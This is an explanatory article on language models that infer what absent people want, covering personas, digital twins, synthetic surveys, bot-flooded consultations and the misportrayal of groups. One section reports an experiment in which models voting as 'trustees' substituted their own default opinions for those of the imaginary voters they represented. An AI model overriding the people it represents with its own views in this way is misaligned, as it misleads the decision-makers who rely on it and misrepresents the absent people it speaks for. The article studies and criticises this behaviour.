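# How AI models infer what absent people would want from text, and how to train and test them to do it faithfully

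## What it means for a model to speak for people who are absent

People ask AI language models what somebody else would want. A transport planner asks how night-shift workers would react to a change to the late buses. A doctor asks what an unconscious patient would choose, and pastes in some old emails and a daughter's recollections. A landlord asks for help with a letter to a tenant who is behind on rent. The right wording depends on what the tenant will find fair or threatening, which the model must infer from the landlord's description alone.

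In each case, the model has to rely on text in place of a person. The workers, the patient and the tenant are *absent stakeholders*, people or groups who are affected by a decision but take no part in the conversation or process that the model serves. The planner, the doctor and the landlord are *users*, the people who are present and give the model its task. A model acts as an *AI proxy* when someone presents its output as what an absent stakeholder wants, thinks or would say. The planner and the doctor ask for this explicitly, while with the landlord's letter it happens as part of another task.

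People who are absent can't correct a model's mistakes about what they want. A user who asks for a draft of their own complaint will notice if it gets the grievance wrong and can fix it. But if a planner asks a model what night-shift workers would think of a new timetable, the workers never see the answer. The planner is unlikely to catch a mistake either, because a planner who already knew what the workers thought would have had little reason to ask. When someone acts on such an answer by changing a timetable, stopping a treatment or sending a letter, a mistake mostly harms the people who were absent.

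People spoke for absent others long before AI, and they are not especially good at it. When a key medical decision is due, about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make it, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points to evidence that the surrogates who then decide for them often predict their wishes wrongly. It is therefore usually fair to compare an AI proxy with another fallible guesser, or with having no guess at all. Asking people directly is better when they are alive, awake and reachable.

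### Present use

Government agencies and pollsters already use models this way. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, has told the public since at least October 2025 that it may use AI to sort and summarise comments on its proposed rules, while humans draft the replies. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to support comment analysis, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the public's views on proposed rules. These are mild cases, because the commenters wrote in and their words stay on file. But an official who reads only the summary relies on a model's account of people who are absent.

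Polling companies go further and generate the answers. Starting in the autumn of 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel gave in-depth interviews. Gallup and the start-up Simile used these to build simulated respondents, as Marlar and Ritter describe in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. Gallup is still testing the method and does not use the results in its published population estimates. YouGov already sells simulated answers from "twins" of its own panel members and offers live surveys to check them. In September 2026, Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

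### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In a stage called pretraining, its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, until it can predict the next word or piece of a word from the ones before. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* gives the example of a moisturiser review that breaks off after "the difference is night and". A well-trained model supplies "day" and can carry on in the voice of a pleased customer.

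To continue a text well, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this account, a model that answers as a night-shift cleaner is using a skill it learned from everything it read about cleaners, whether or not cleaners wrote it.

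The *prompt* is everything the model is given when it answers: the question, any instructions, and any documents the user has pasted in. Some systems add *retrieval*, searching a collection for relevant passages and giving them to the model or to a human reader. Anyone checking an answer can read the prompt and the retrieved passages, but tracing a sentence back to particular training texts is much harder and often impossible. So if the planner asks a question about night-shift workers with no documents or retrieved passages, the answer rests mostly on training material that the planner cannot examine.

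Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) separated these sources of information in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, where models voted on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston in a simulated referendum. The ballot listed 27 transit packages, which combined three levels each of bus fare, sales tax and a fee on drivers. For some agents, the only information about a community was what the model had learned in pretraining. Others also received local figures in the prompt, such as household spending, income and reliance on transit. A third set represented an average resident of the city. The agents also received a conventional travel model's estimates of each package's effects.

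The votes broadly matched the packages that the travel model ranked highest, except that the agents disliked taxes more. Agents running on GPT-4o also favored lower taxes and higher driver fees in Houston than in Chicago, which Yan and colleagues read as a hint that the model had some awareness of local politics. They may be right, but matching a travel model doesn't establish what the residents of either city think. The comparison also doesn't show whether the dislike of taxes reflects Chicagoans' views or comes from the language models.

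### Personas, twins, samples and further training

The simplest way to get a model to answer for somebody is a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a person of a given kind. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that does this during live discussions. It transcribed the conversation at a 19-person student assembly on making a campus greener and generated three people its decisions might affect, each with a race, gender, income, occupation, political leaning and life story. Local business owners came up often. One of these personas complained that the students' idealism might overlook economic realities, and began "From my experience", although the model had invented both the business owner and the experience.

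The delegates still found the exercise useful. They agreed strongly that it had prompted discussion of missing perspectives, and some added questions about the cost to small businesses to their list for an expert panel. One delegate worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested that it raise missing points without presenting them as coming from people. This is a good suggestion, because a point about costs can be worth discussing whoever thought of it, but a claim that local business owners hold a certain view could be false.

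Researchers can tie a persona more closely to reality by basing it on a real person. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) turns each survey respondent into a written description of their background, politics, travel habits, experience with fuel and attitudes to climate, and uses these descriptions to simulate how opinion on a transport policy shifts.

A *digital twin* is a model given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) examined twins that were each given their human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all, on topics including personality, reasoning and money. They compared these twins with personas given only 14 demographic facts and with an "empty" persona given no personal information. Commercial interest in digital twins is strong, and Simile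 alone has raised $100 million.

A *synthetic sample* is a set of survey answers that a model generates for many simulated respondents, meant to stand for a population. The respondents may be twins of real people, as at YouGov, or personas invented from demographic categories. The two kinds can look identical in a table of percentages. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes persona prompting as the common building block wherever recruiting real participants is slow or expensive.

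All of these methods change only the prompt. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. The examples can describe groups or individuals, and *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reviews work of both kinds. One team trained a model on 70,000 pairings of a population subgroup with its survey responses, and reduced the gap between predicted and human answers by up to 46%. Another used 2.9 million individual responses from about 400,000 participants in social-science experiments. Ethicists have discussed fine-tuning a model on a single patient's emails and posts, a proposal that Marchegiani (2026) disputes in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Fine-tuning can work well with enough data, but *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) cautions that it is expensive to run and closely tied to its training data.

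### Whose words the model has

All of these methods depend on who wrote the text. *First-person text* is written or spoken by the people being represented, and *second-hand text* is about them but comes from someone else. The patient's old emails are first-person text, and the daughter's recollections are second-hand. The landlord's model has only second-hand text about the tenant, and that text comes from someone with money at stake.

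*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can use first-person text to stand in for someone at a meeting. The study used 137 recorded meetings in which four people design a remote control, and treated one participant as absent. The early part of each recording provided a profile of that person's role, expertise and way of talking, and a briefing on what they might want to raise. The system then took the person's place for the rest of the meeting, and Khan and colleagues scored it against the points the person actually made.

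A model guided only by a prompt stayed silent at 51.4% of the moments in a meeting when the person it represented had something to contribute. A version that kept a running record of the meeting (who held which position, what was still open, what others had already covered) cut that to 2.5%. It also doubled the score for recovering the person's points, from 26.1 to 52.2. Much of the failure here was omitting what the person would have said, though people usually picture a bad proxy as one that misstates someone's views. An absent person has even less chance of noticing an omission than a misstatement.

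First-person text doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. Someone who writes to an official may exaggerate, and a survey respondent can answer only the questions the researcher included. Some text is partly first-person and partly second-hand, as when a journalist quotes a bus passenger but chooses which of the passenger's words to print. Second-hand text can be careful and fair, but it carries a particular risk of *misportrayal*, which is describing a group as outsiders imagine it rather than as its members describe themselves. A related fault is *flattening*, or reporting less disagreement within a group than there is. Flattening can happen even when every source is first-person, if the model turns forty different letters into one opinion.

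### The night bus

An invented example shows where such errors come in. A city is considering replacing a night bus with vans that passengers book on demand. The bus has 1,000 riders, and 60% of them object to the change, but the council does not know this. It has 200 texts about the proposal, 40 of them written by riders. An official gives the texts to a model and asks what the riders want.

The official first has to decide what the answer is for and what standard it should meet. Listing objections that the council may have overlooked is a different task from estimating how many riders object. The official also has to decide which wishes count. Under *substituted judgment*, a standard familiar from medicine, the proxy tries to decide as the absent person would have decided. Under the *best-interests standard*, the proxy looks for what is good for that person, whatever they would have said.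 These standards can lead to different answers, since a model might conclude that the vans would get most riders home sooner and that most riders would still vote against them.

The next step is to find out which 40 of the texts the riders wrote, who wrote the others and why, and which riders wrote nothing. Only after that can anyone start to infer from the texts what people think, including people whose views appear nowhere in the file. Those views will conflict. A rider who finishes work at four in the morning and a rider who cannot use a booking app may both object but need different remedies, and others will be glad of the vans. Combining these views into one account that the council can use, while preserving their differences, is a separate step that can introduce its own errors.

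Developers can also train a model to speak for absent people more faithfully, which means deciding whose judgment of a good answer it should learn from. The last step is to test the model's answer against what the riders themselves want. The figure to check against is 60% in the invented city, but in a real city someone would have to ask the riders.

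## Deciding what the proxy is for and which wishes it should report

The official with 200 texts about the night bus could want any of three things from a model. The first is a reminder of points that riders might raise and the council has forgotten. The second is evidence, such as an estimate of how many riders object and why. The third is a substitute for asking the riders, an answer that the council can file or even count as their vote.

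The same output could serve all three purposes, but a mistake would do much more harm in some than in others. The council loses ten minutes if the model suggests that the vans might not take wheelchairs and they do. But if the model reports that most riders are content and the council cancels a public hearing as a result, the riders lose their chance to disagree.

### Raising a point that nobody in the room has made

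Fulay and Roy built their campus tool to give reminders of this kind. They had seen participants in an earlier student assembly struggle to play assigned characters convincingly, so they gave that job to GPT-4o. Four groups of four or five students spent half an hour drafting questions for an expert panel while the tool transcribed what they said. Each group then read about the people the tool had invented, picked one, and read what that person disagreed with and found missing. The facilitator could also have the tool write a question for the panel from that person's point of view.

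The students liked the objections, which some described as a way to get "blind spots on demand". They were less keen on the questions, which they found general or repetitive, and they left most of them off their final list. This is probably partly because the tool's instructions were to keep questions "relatively general". Under the same instructions, the model also had to say what each persona disagreed with, avoid being too polite, and include at least one persona with little interest in sustainability. So an invented business owner's objection to the students' plans followed from the instructions and isn't evidence that real business owners would object.

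Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they never consulted the business owners or campus staff the personas portrayed. They also had no comparison group, so ordinary role-play might have worked just as well. The students' self-rated empathy for people with other views on sustainability rose by about 0.6 points, but other discussions they had been in that day may have contributed. The 19 students were volunteers who already cared about the subject, and they are too few to settle whether the tool is useful. A larger sample of students still couldn't show that the tool is accurate, because students don't know what business owners think.

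Some of the students began to treat the personas as real people. One defended a business owner called Tony by explaining that "he can't afford to care" about climate change. Another wanted to hear from a persona who seemed to represent "people like my mom". In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin uses the term *audience conferral* for when someone becomes a group's informal representative because an audience treats them as one. Salkin's examples are human, from Greta Thunberg to a neighbour at a city council meeting, but the students did much the same with Tony. An audience can treat a tool as a spokesperson even when its designer intended it only as a reminder.

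A designer can reduce this risk by dropping the personas, as one delegate suggested, and by phrasing each point as a question about the policy, such as "Who pays for this, and can they afford it?"

### The case against replacing people

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. Alcoff warned, as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, that privileged people who do this have in many cases reinforced the oppression of the group they spoke for.

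The notes list three rules that might prevent this, and each has a problem. If people may speak only for their own group, someone has to decide who belongs to it, and it is unclear whether a person who took the night bus twice counts as a rider. If people may speak only for themselves, they may be abandoning a duty to speak out against oppression. If some people may speak for others, someone has to choose them. Only the last rule could let a language model speak, because it is not a night bus rider and has no personal interest in the service. The riders are the obvious people to choose it, but in the council's case they have not done so.

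In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) is hopeful about AI advice on questions of justice and would let policymakers use simulated people to anticipate objections or spot unequal burdens. But Neuman argues that a government can't meet a duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls doing so "technocratic ventriloquism". People have political standing as well as opinions. Even if a model got every rider's view right, the riders would still need a way to correct it, challenge how it weighed their views and take part in the decision.

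Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what democracy is good for. They list six values:

- **Equality:** every citizen has an equal say.
- **Authorisation:** citizens give leaders their power and hold them to account.
- **Participation:** taking part in politics is good in itself.
- **Conciliation:** people with competing interests find compromises, and the losers have reason to accept the result.
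- **Transformation:** people change their views by engaging with one another.
- **Collective intelligence:** a decision draws on what many people know.

Lazar and Manuali then argue that several of the values would suffer even if AI agents could predict each voter's judgments well, perhaps better than politicians do. Someone who leaves politics to an agent no longer takes part in it. The agents work from what a person said in an earlier survey, so they miss the changes of mind that come from arguing with an opponent. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the agents would think as differently from one another as the people they represent, or come up with new proposals as active citizens do.

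Lazar and Manuali accept that some of these values matter less when the stakes are low, and a bus route has lower stakes than an election. But riders who attend a hearing also have some power to refuse a bad compromise. They can embarrass the council and get it to look for a better one. A model can output an objection, but the council can ignore it without consequence.

How much harm a substitute does also depends on why the group is absent. Mills and Sætra's *Algorithms in the room* distinguishes groups that decision-makers have overlooked from groups they oppose. If the council forgot about cleaners who finish work at four in the morning, a reminder may be enough. But if it knows about the cleaners and wants the money for something else, more information won't help them. Simulated riders could make things worse, because the council could cite them as proof that it had considered everyone.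 A group that faces opposition may do better to use a model itself, for expertise it can't afford to hire and for help putting its case to officials, and the riders would then be users rather than absent people.

### The reply that nobody else will speak for them

Defenders of AI proxies can reply that the riders would not have been at the meeting anyway. Mills and Sætra ask why decision-makers don't simply invite the people concerned, and answer that some groups can't take part because of time, cost or poor infrastructure. Others want nothing to do with the body asking them.

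Human stand-ins have problems too. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz, 2020) describes how the philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò, a Black academic who sees himself as part of an elite, feels uneasy when professional audiences ask him to speak for poor Black people. Townsend notes that listeners may treat a member of a subordinated group as its voice even when that person denies having the authority to speak for it. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin, 2021) also finds that some people become representatives against their will or without knowing it, but argues that informal representation plays a crucial part in advancing groups' interests. The alternative to an AI proxy may therefore be the one rider a councillor happens to know.

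In the bus case, the reply fails because the riders are easy to find. An official could question a few dozen of them on the night bus in one night. Mills and Sætra cite a review in which saving money was the most common argument for simulating people. A tight budget is a good reason to ask fewer riders, but it rarely justifies asking none. Cheap proxies could also make the reply come true because, as Fulay and Roy warn, organisations that have them may put less effort into recruiting real participants.

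Even an unrepresentative human has advantages over a model's persona, which has no standing with the group and nothing to lose by misdescribing it. A rider who knows the councillor can suggest asking the people who get on at the hospital, and the other riders can disown that rider. Táíwò objected in print to the role that audiences gave him.

The reply is more convincing when people have been invited to take part and have ignored the invitation. Fund managers vote on company decisions for many small investors, often knowing little about what those investors want. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of eligible investors did. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative that learns their preferences and predicts their vote on each proposal. The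 fund would then add up the predictions, weighted by how much each person had invested.

In this scheme, investors supply and update their own views, and they can authorise the representative and hold it to account. The night bus riders have no such control over the official's model. The scheme is still a proposal, and its designers concede that investors might become even less attentive once an agent votes for them.

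Anyone can use a model to raise a point for discussion, since people can judge the point for themselves. A model can supply evidence about people's opinions if someone has checked it against those people. It should stand in for a person only if that person has agreed, or if the person can't answer and somebody has to decide anyway. In the second case, a named human should still make the decision and be accountable for it.

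### Four meanings of "what they want"

Once the role is clear, the official still has to say which wishes the model should report. Suppose a hospital cleaner wrote "Keep the bus" to the council last spring. The council has since added a telephone booking line to its plan and a promise that a van will arrive within 15 minutes. There are at least four ways to say what the cleaner wants now.

- The cleaner's *stated wish* is to keep the bus.
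- *Substituted judgment* asks how the cleaner would answer if the council presented the new plan today.
- The *best-interests standard* asks which plan would leave the cleaner better off.
- *Considered judgment* is what the cleaner would say after studying the plan, hearing from people who disagree and perhaps trying the vans for a month.

These can all differ. For example, the cleaner might reject the new plan because they distrust the council, yet be better off under it and come to accept it after a month.

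Stated wishes are the easiest to verify, but they go out of date and cover only what people thought to mention. Neuman points out that they can also rest on misinformation or come from people who have adapted to bad conditions. A cleaner who has never had a reliable bus may not think to ask for one. Substituted judgment avoids some of these problems but needs a prediction, which can be wrong. The best-interests standard lets the proxy overrule the person. Considered judgment sounds more respectful, but it describes an answer the person hasn't given yet.

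Political theorists have long debated a similar choice. A *delegate* votes as the people they represent would vote, while a *trustee* votes for what the trustee thinks is best. Edmund Burke took the trustee's side in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Hanna Pitkin found some truth on both sides in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that representatives have to use their own judgment, but that if they keep acting against their constituents' wishes, they owe them a good explanation in terms of the constituents' interests. AI proxies could follow the same rule. A proxy that reports what would be good for the riders should also report what they say they want, and explain any difference.

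### An experiment with delegates and trustees

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this choice changes a model's answers. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models, all now old, then voted on 15 topics on these voters' behalf. Experts broadly agree on five of the topics, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, but not on the other ten, which include abortion and immigration. Each topic appeared in two opposite wordings.

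For the delegate votes, the researchers asked a model how each person would vote. They did not get the trustee votes by telling a model to act as a trustee. Instead, the model scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the policy passed and if it failed, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then turned the scores into a vote. If w is the weight on the short term, the value of each outcome is:

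value = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score

The vote is "yes" if passing the policy has the higher value. A second version of the method scored six five-year periods and gave less weight to the later ones.

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote against universal healthcare because of her politics. In the trustee version, Claude gave these scores:

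| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Policy passes | 55 | 70 |
| Policy fails | 75 | 50 |

If only the long term counts, Maria's vote is "yes", by 70 to 50. If only the short term counts, it is "no", by 75 to 55. The two outcomes tie at 62.5 when both terms count equally. So the scores alone don't determine Maria's vote, and whoever sets the weight w strongly influences it.

The researchers also recorded each model's *default* vote, which is how it voted with no voter to represent. On the contested topics, these defaults leaned liberal. The next table shows how often each model's votes on those topics matched its default, first when it acted as a delegate and then when it acted as a trustee that gave heavy weight to the long term.

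| Votes on contested topics | Delegate matches default | Trustee matches default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

The trustee method moved all four models towards their own opinions, and most of the movement came from Republican and lower-income voters. For example, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% of the imaginary voters.

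On the topics where experts agree, the trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini, however, agreed with experts slightly less often as a trustee, mainly because its scores on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

The experiment can't establish that trustees are wise where experts agree and biased where they don't. On the expert-consensus topics, the models' default votes already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases, so a model that simply moved towards its own opinion would also have moved towards the experts. Telling wisdom from bias would require topics on which the models' own opinions are wrong.

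The voters were also imaginary, so nobody can say whether the delegate votes match those of real people, or whether the trustee votes would serve anyone's interests. The scoring was based mainly on personal benefit, which leaves little room for principle. Another imaginary voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65, but as a trustee, it scored her long-term benefit at 90 with the pension and 40 without. Real voters often turn down money for reasons like Margaret's, and it isn't obvious that they are mistaken about their interests.

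The results still suggest that an official who asks a model what would be best for the riders may get more of the model's own opinion than one who asks what the riders would say.

Predicting people's considered judgment may carry the same risk. The shareholder proposal from Fulay and colleagues suggests that better models could eventually predict how an investor would vote with far more time and knowledge. The model has to predict how the extra knowledge would change the person's views, and it may predict that informed people would agree with its own answers. Researchers could test its predictions by giving real people the time and information. The same proposal discusses assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors who would meet to weigh ethical trade-offs, and researchers could compare a model's predictions with the members' conclusions.

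### People who do not exist yet

Suppose the council asks what night bus riders will want in 2045. Some of those riders are children today, and others have not been born. The unborn have no stated wishes and have left no record a model could use to form a substituted judgment. The council can't give them time to reflect either.

A model could try to predict what the residents of 2045 will want, but that depends partly on what the council does now. If the council scraps the bus, people who need it may move away or buy cars, and the residents of 2045 may not miss it. If the council keeps the bus, more people may come to rely on it. So there is no single set of future wishes to predict before the council decides.

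Mills and Sætra describe a similar problem with living people, whose objections to an oil project would change if the project led to their eviction. They add that a model trained in 2022 interprets the events of 2025 through language patterns it learned in 2022. A gap of twenty years would be much harder to overcome.

A claim about what future riders want is therefore either a claim about their interests or a forecast. "People who work at night will need a safe and affordable way home" is about interests, and it is fairly secure because it would hold for almost any wishes they turn out to have. "Most riders in 2045 will prefer to book by phone" is a forecast, so it needs a probability, a list of assumptions and some evidence that similar forecasts have come true. A persona from 2045 who regrets the loss of the bus blurs this distinction and makes a guess sound like a real rider's testimony.

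People who are not yet born cannot speak for themselves, which is a good reason to put their interests on the agenda. A model can help list those interests, but someone still has to decide how much the riders of 2045 count against today's riders. Like the weight that settled Maria's vote, this is a value judgment, and the council should make it openly.

The table below matches the main uses of a proxy to a standard and to the evidence that each one needs.

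| What the proxy does | Standard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a point that others may have missed | None, if it makes no claim about what anyone wants | Facts that bear on the point itself, such as costs |
| Reports what people have said | Stated wishes | First-person texts, with dates, and a note of who is missing |
| Estimates what a group thinks of a new plan | Substituted judgment | Answers from a sample of the group, to compare with the estimate |
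| Estimates what a group would think after reflection | Considered judgment | Conclusions of real members who had time and information |
| Advises whoever must decide for a person who cannot answer | Substituted judgment, then best interests where the record runs out | The person's own words, and evidence about what would help or harm them |
| Votes for someone who has agreed to it | Whichever standard that person chose | The person's own instructions, a check against their real votes, and a way to overrule the proxy |
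| Speaks about future people | Interests or a forecast, labelled as such | Needs that hold under many possible futures, or a record of accurate forecasts |
| Replaces consultation with people who could be asked | No standard is enough | The people's own answers |

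## Gathering the texts and finding out who wrote them

The council's file on the night bus contains 200 texts, and riders wrote 40 of them. The other 160 come from people with some other connection to the route, such as drivers, residents, taxi firms, councillors and local reporters. Suppose that 60% of the riders' texts object to the vans, which matches the share of all 1,000 riders who object. Suppose also that in 90% of the other texts, the author reports that riders object. A model that gives every text equal weight will arrive at

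0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84%

when the true figure is 60%.

The model's arithmetic is right, and the error could arise without anyone lying. A reporter may have quoted the angriest passengers, and a councillor may have repeated what the reporter wrote. The error is the share of second-hand texts times the gap between outsiders' reports and riders' own views, or 0.8 × 30 = 24 percentage points. A file of 2,000 texts in the same proportions would also give 84%, though the official would probably trust it more.

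Setting the second-hand texts aside removes the error here only because the 40 riders who wrote happen to be typical. If riders who objected were twice as likely to write as riders who didn't, 30 of the 40 texts would come from riders who objected, and the estimate from the riders' own words would be 75%.

### Who writes and who doesn't

In late 2023, the UK government consulted the public on phasing out tobacco sales and on discouraging young people from vaping. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) compares respondents' ages with those of the population. People aged 45 to 54 made up 24.3% of individual respondents but 13.2% of the population, while people aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of respondents and 8.7% of the population. Only 248 of about 27,000 individuals gave an age under 18, so anyone who used these replies to find out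 what would put teenagers off vaping would mostly be reading adults' opinions.

Some people leave little writing, so a model's training data contains less about them. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) tested personas that differed by religion, gender and political affiliation in Bangladesh, a country that supplies relatively little training text. Every model did much worse than human respondents.

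Organisations write many consultation responses. *Constructing and contesting industry's role in multistakeholder governance* examined 135 responses to World Health Organization consultations that discussed how far industry should take part in health policy. Non-governmental organisations wrote 43.7% of them, trade associations 27.4% and national governments 10.4%.

Organisations also write text for other people to send. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26% of submissions from individual vape users to an Australian consultation contained template text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. A vape user who uses a template may well agree with it, but the industry chose the arguments, so the submission is weak evidence of which arguments matter most to vape users.

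Texts also go out of date, sometimes within a year or two, so the date someone wrote a text matters more than the date the official found it. The UK government's report cites survey figures in which the share of adult vape users in Britain who mainly used disposable vapes rose from 2.3% in 2021 to 31% in 2023. An accurate account of what vape users wanted in 2021 would have been little help with a ban on disposables two years later.

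### A consultation in which bots outnumbered people

The same UK consultation received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care judged that bots had submitted 90,835 of them, about three quarters. It discarded these and analysed the remaining 27,921.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied the episode for the journal *Tobacco Control*, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions if every response had been included, but 79.6% supported them once the bots were removed.

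The department identified the bot responses because their data didn't fit the path that a person takes through the online form, and many duplicates had arrived at high speed from a few internet addresses. All but two of the 90,835 responses covered only three questions, and none included a written comment. The bots therefore wouldn't have affected a model's summary of the written comments, but a model that read the table of percentages would have got the public's view backwards.

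Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's classification because it refused to release the technical data. They also couldn't establish who sent the responses, although they thought the scale and consistency suggested a coordinated campaign. Nor did they identify the technology used. The press described the senders as AI bots, but ticking three boxes many thousands of times doesn't require a language model.

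Language models make it easier to send fake responses with plausible comments. In *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), the campaign group Generation Without Tobacco reports that the Dutch outlet Pointer investigated an EU consultation and accused Philip Morris of using AI to generate responses that looked like the views of ordinary citizens. If that is right, officials can't rely on the absence of comments to detect future campaigns of this kind.

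The timing of responses can still help identify fake ones. *Attack of the bots* describes an online survey of men who have sex with men, an often hard-to-reach group. The survey received 13 responses in six months, all apparently genuine. Then someone posted the link on social media, and more than 500 responses arrived in one hour. Twenty-four respondents gave the same written answer about how dating apps made them feel.

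Similar wording alone is poor evidence of fraud, though. The 18,480 responses to a consultation on taxing safer nicotine products drew suspicion because many made the same points. A writer in The Critic replied that these were obvious arguments for ordinary people to make about such a tax. Similarly, forty night bus riders might all write that they have no other way home because it is true.

An organiser who collects nothing about the respondents can't settle such questions afterwards. When Ireland consulted on vaping, the health department gathered no identifying information from its 15,821 respondents. According to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), the department said it therefore couldn't identify any response as fraudulent. It accepted responses from anyone who ticked a box saying they lived in Ireland, even though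 a US lobbying group had publicised the consultation.

### Why a group's name brings up outsiders' descriptions

An official can remove bots and set second-hand texts aside, but the model has also learned about bus riders from its training data, which nobody has sorted in this way. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why this is likely to make the model misportray people.

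Training text rarely records who wrote it. When a blind person reviews a hotel, the review usually doesn't show that its author is blind, so a model can't learn from it how blind people write about hotels. The word "blind" appears in discussions of blindness, which are often written by sighted people. A model prompted to answer as a blind person therefore draws more on text *about* blind people than on text *by* them. Similarly, planners and journalists write about "night-shift workers who depend on public transport", but few riders describe themselves that way.

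Wang and colleagues tested for the effect with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, the researchers collected three sets of about 100 answers to the same open-ended question:

- **Self-descriptions**, in which members of the group answered for themselves.
- **Imitations**, in which people outside the group answered as they thought a member would.
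- **Model answers**, which followed the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America."

They then deleted words such as "woman" or "Black person", so that the labels themselves couldn't produce a match, and measured whether the model's answers were closer to the self-descriptions or to the imitations. One measure converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the nearest self-description and the nearest imitation. Five others compared wording, average similarity in meaning, or ratings on a five-point scale.

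The four models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Each model was compared on six measures, so each question gave 24 comparisons per identity. The table shows in how many comparisons the model was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations. The first column of results covers a question about what it is like to be a member of the group in America, and the second covers two questions about politics.

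| Identity | Life in America | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Generation Z | No majority | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | No majority | 26 of 48 |

The other identities showed no such consistent pattern. The effect was also absent when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword one positively, because people's identities made little difference to those answers.

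In one example of misportrayal, GPT-4 responded about immigration as a person with impaired vision. It wrote that it might see the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well mention eyesight first, but a blind person with views on immigration has little reason to mention it.

White people top the first column, so misportrayal doesn't affect only marginalised groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal depends on who talks about the group. White Americans seldom mention their own race, and when the word "White" appears, someone else has often written it. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The same is probably true of night bus riders, because most public writing about a bus route comes from people who plan, fund or report on it.

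The study is limited evidence for this explanation. The 24 comparisons overlap heavily because several measures score the same answers, so 18 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 18 independent successes would be. Wang and colleagues also didn't count who had written about whom in the training data. The models' answers had the pattern that their explanation predicts, but other causes could also produce it, such as later training that makes models careful and earnest whenever a prompt mentions disability.

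### Two partial remedies

Wang and colleagues' first remedy also offers some support for their explanation. If the problem is that a group's label appears mostly in text about the group, then a cue that appears beside people's own writing, such as an author's name, should work better. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to what Black men and women had written about themselves. Some gap remained, Llama-2 was an exception for Black men, and names improved the answers less for White people.

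Names can't help when they don't reveal the trait in question, such as having impaired vision or taking the bus home at four in the morning.

The study also found flattening, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on every question and nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only about three of the five points on the rating scale. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns. The human answers varied more, and one respondent used both "he" and "they". Training that rewards a model for the most likely continuation encourages this sameness.

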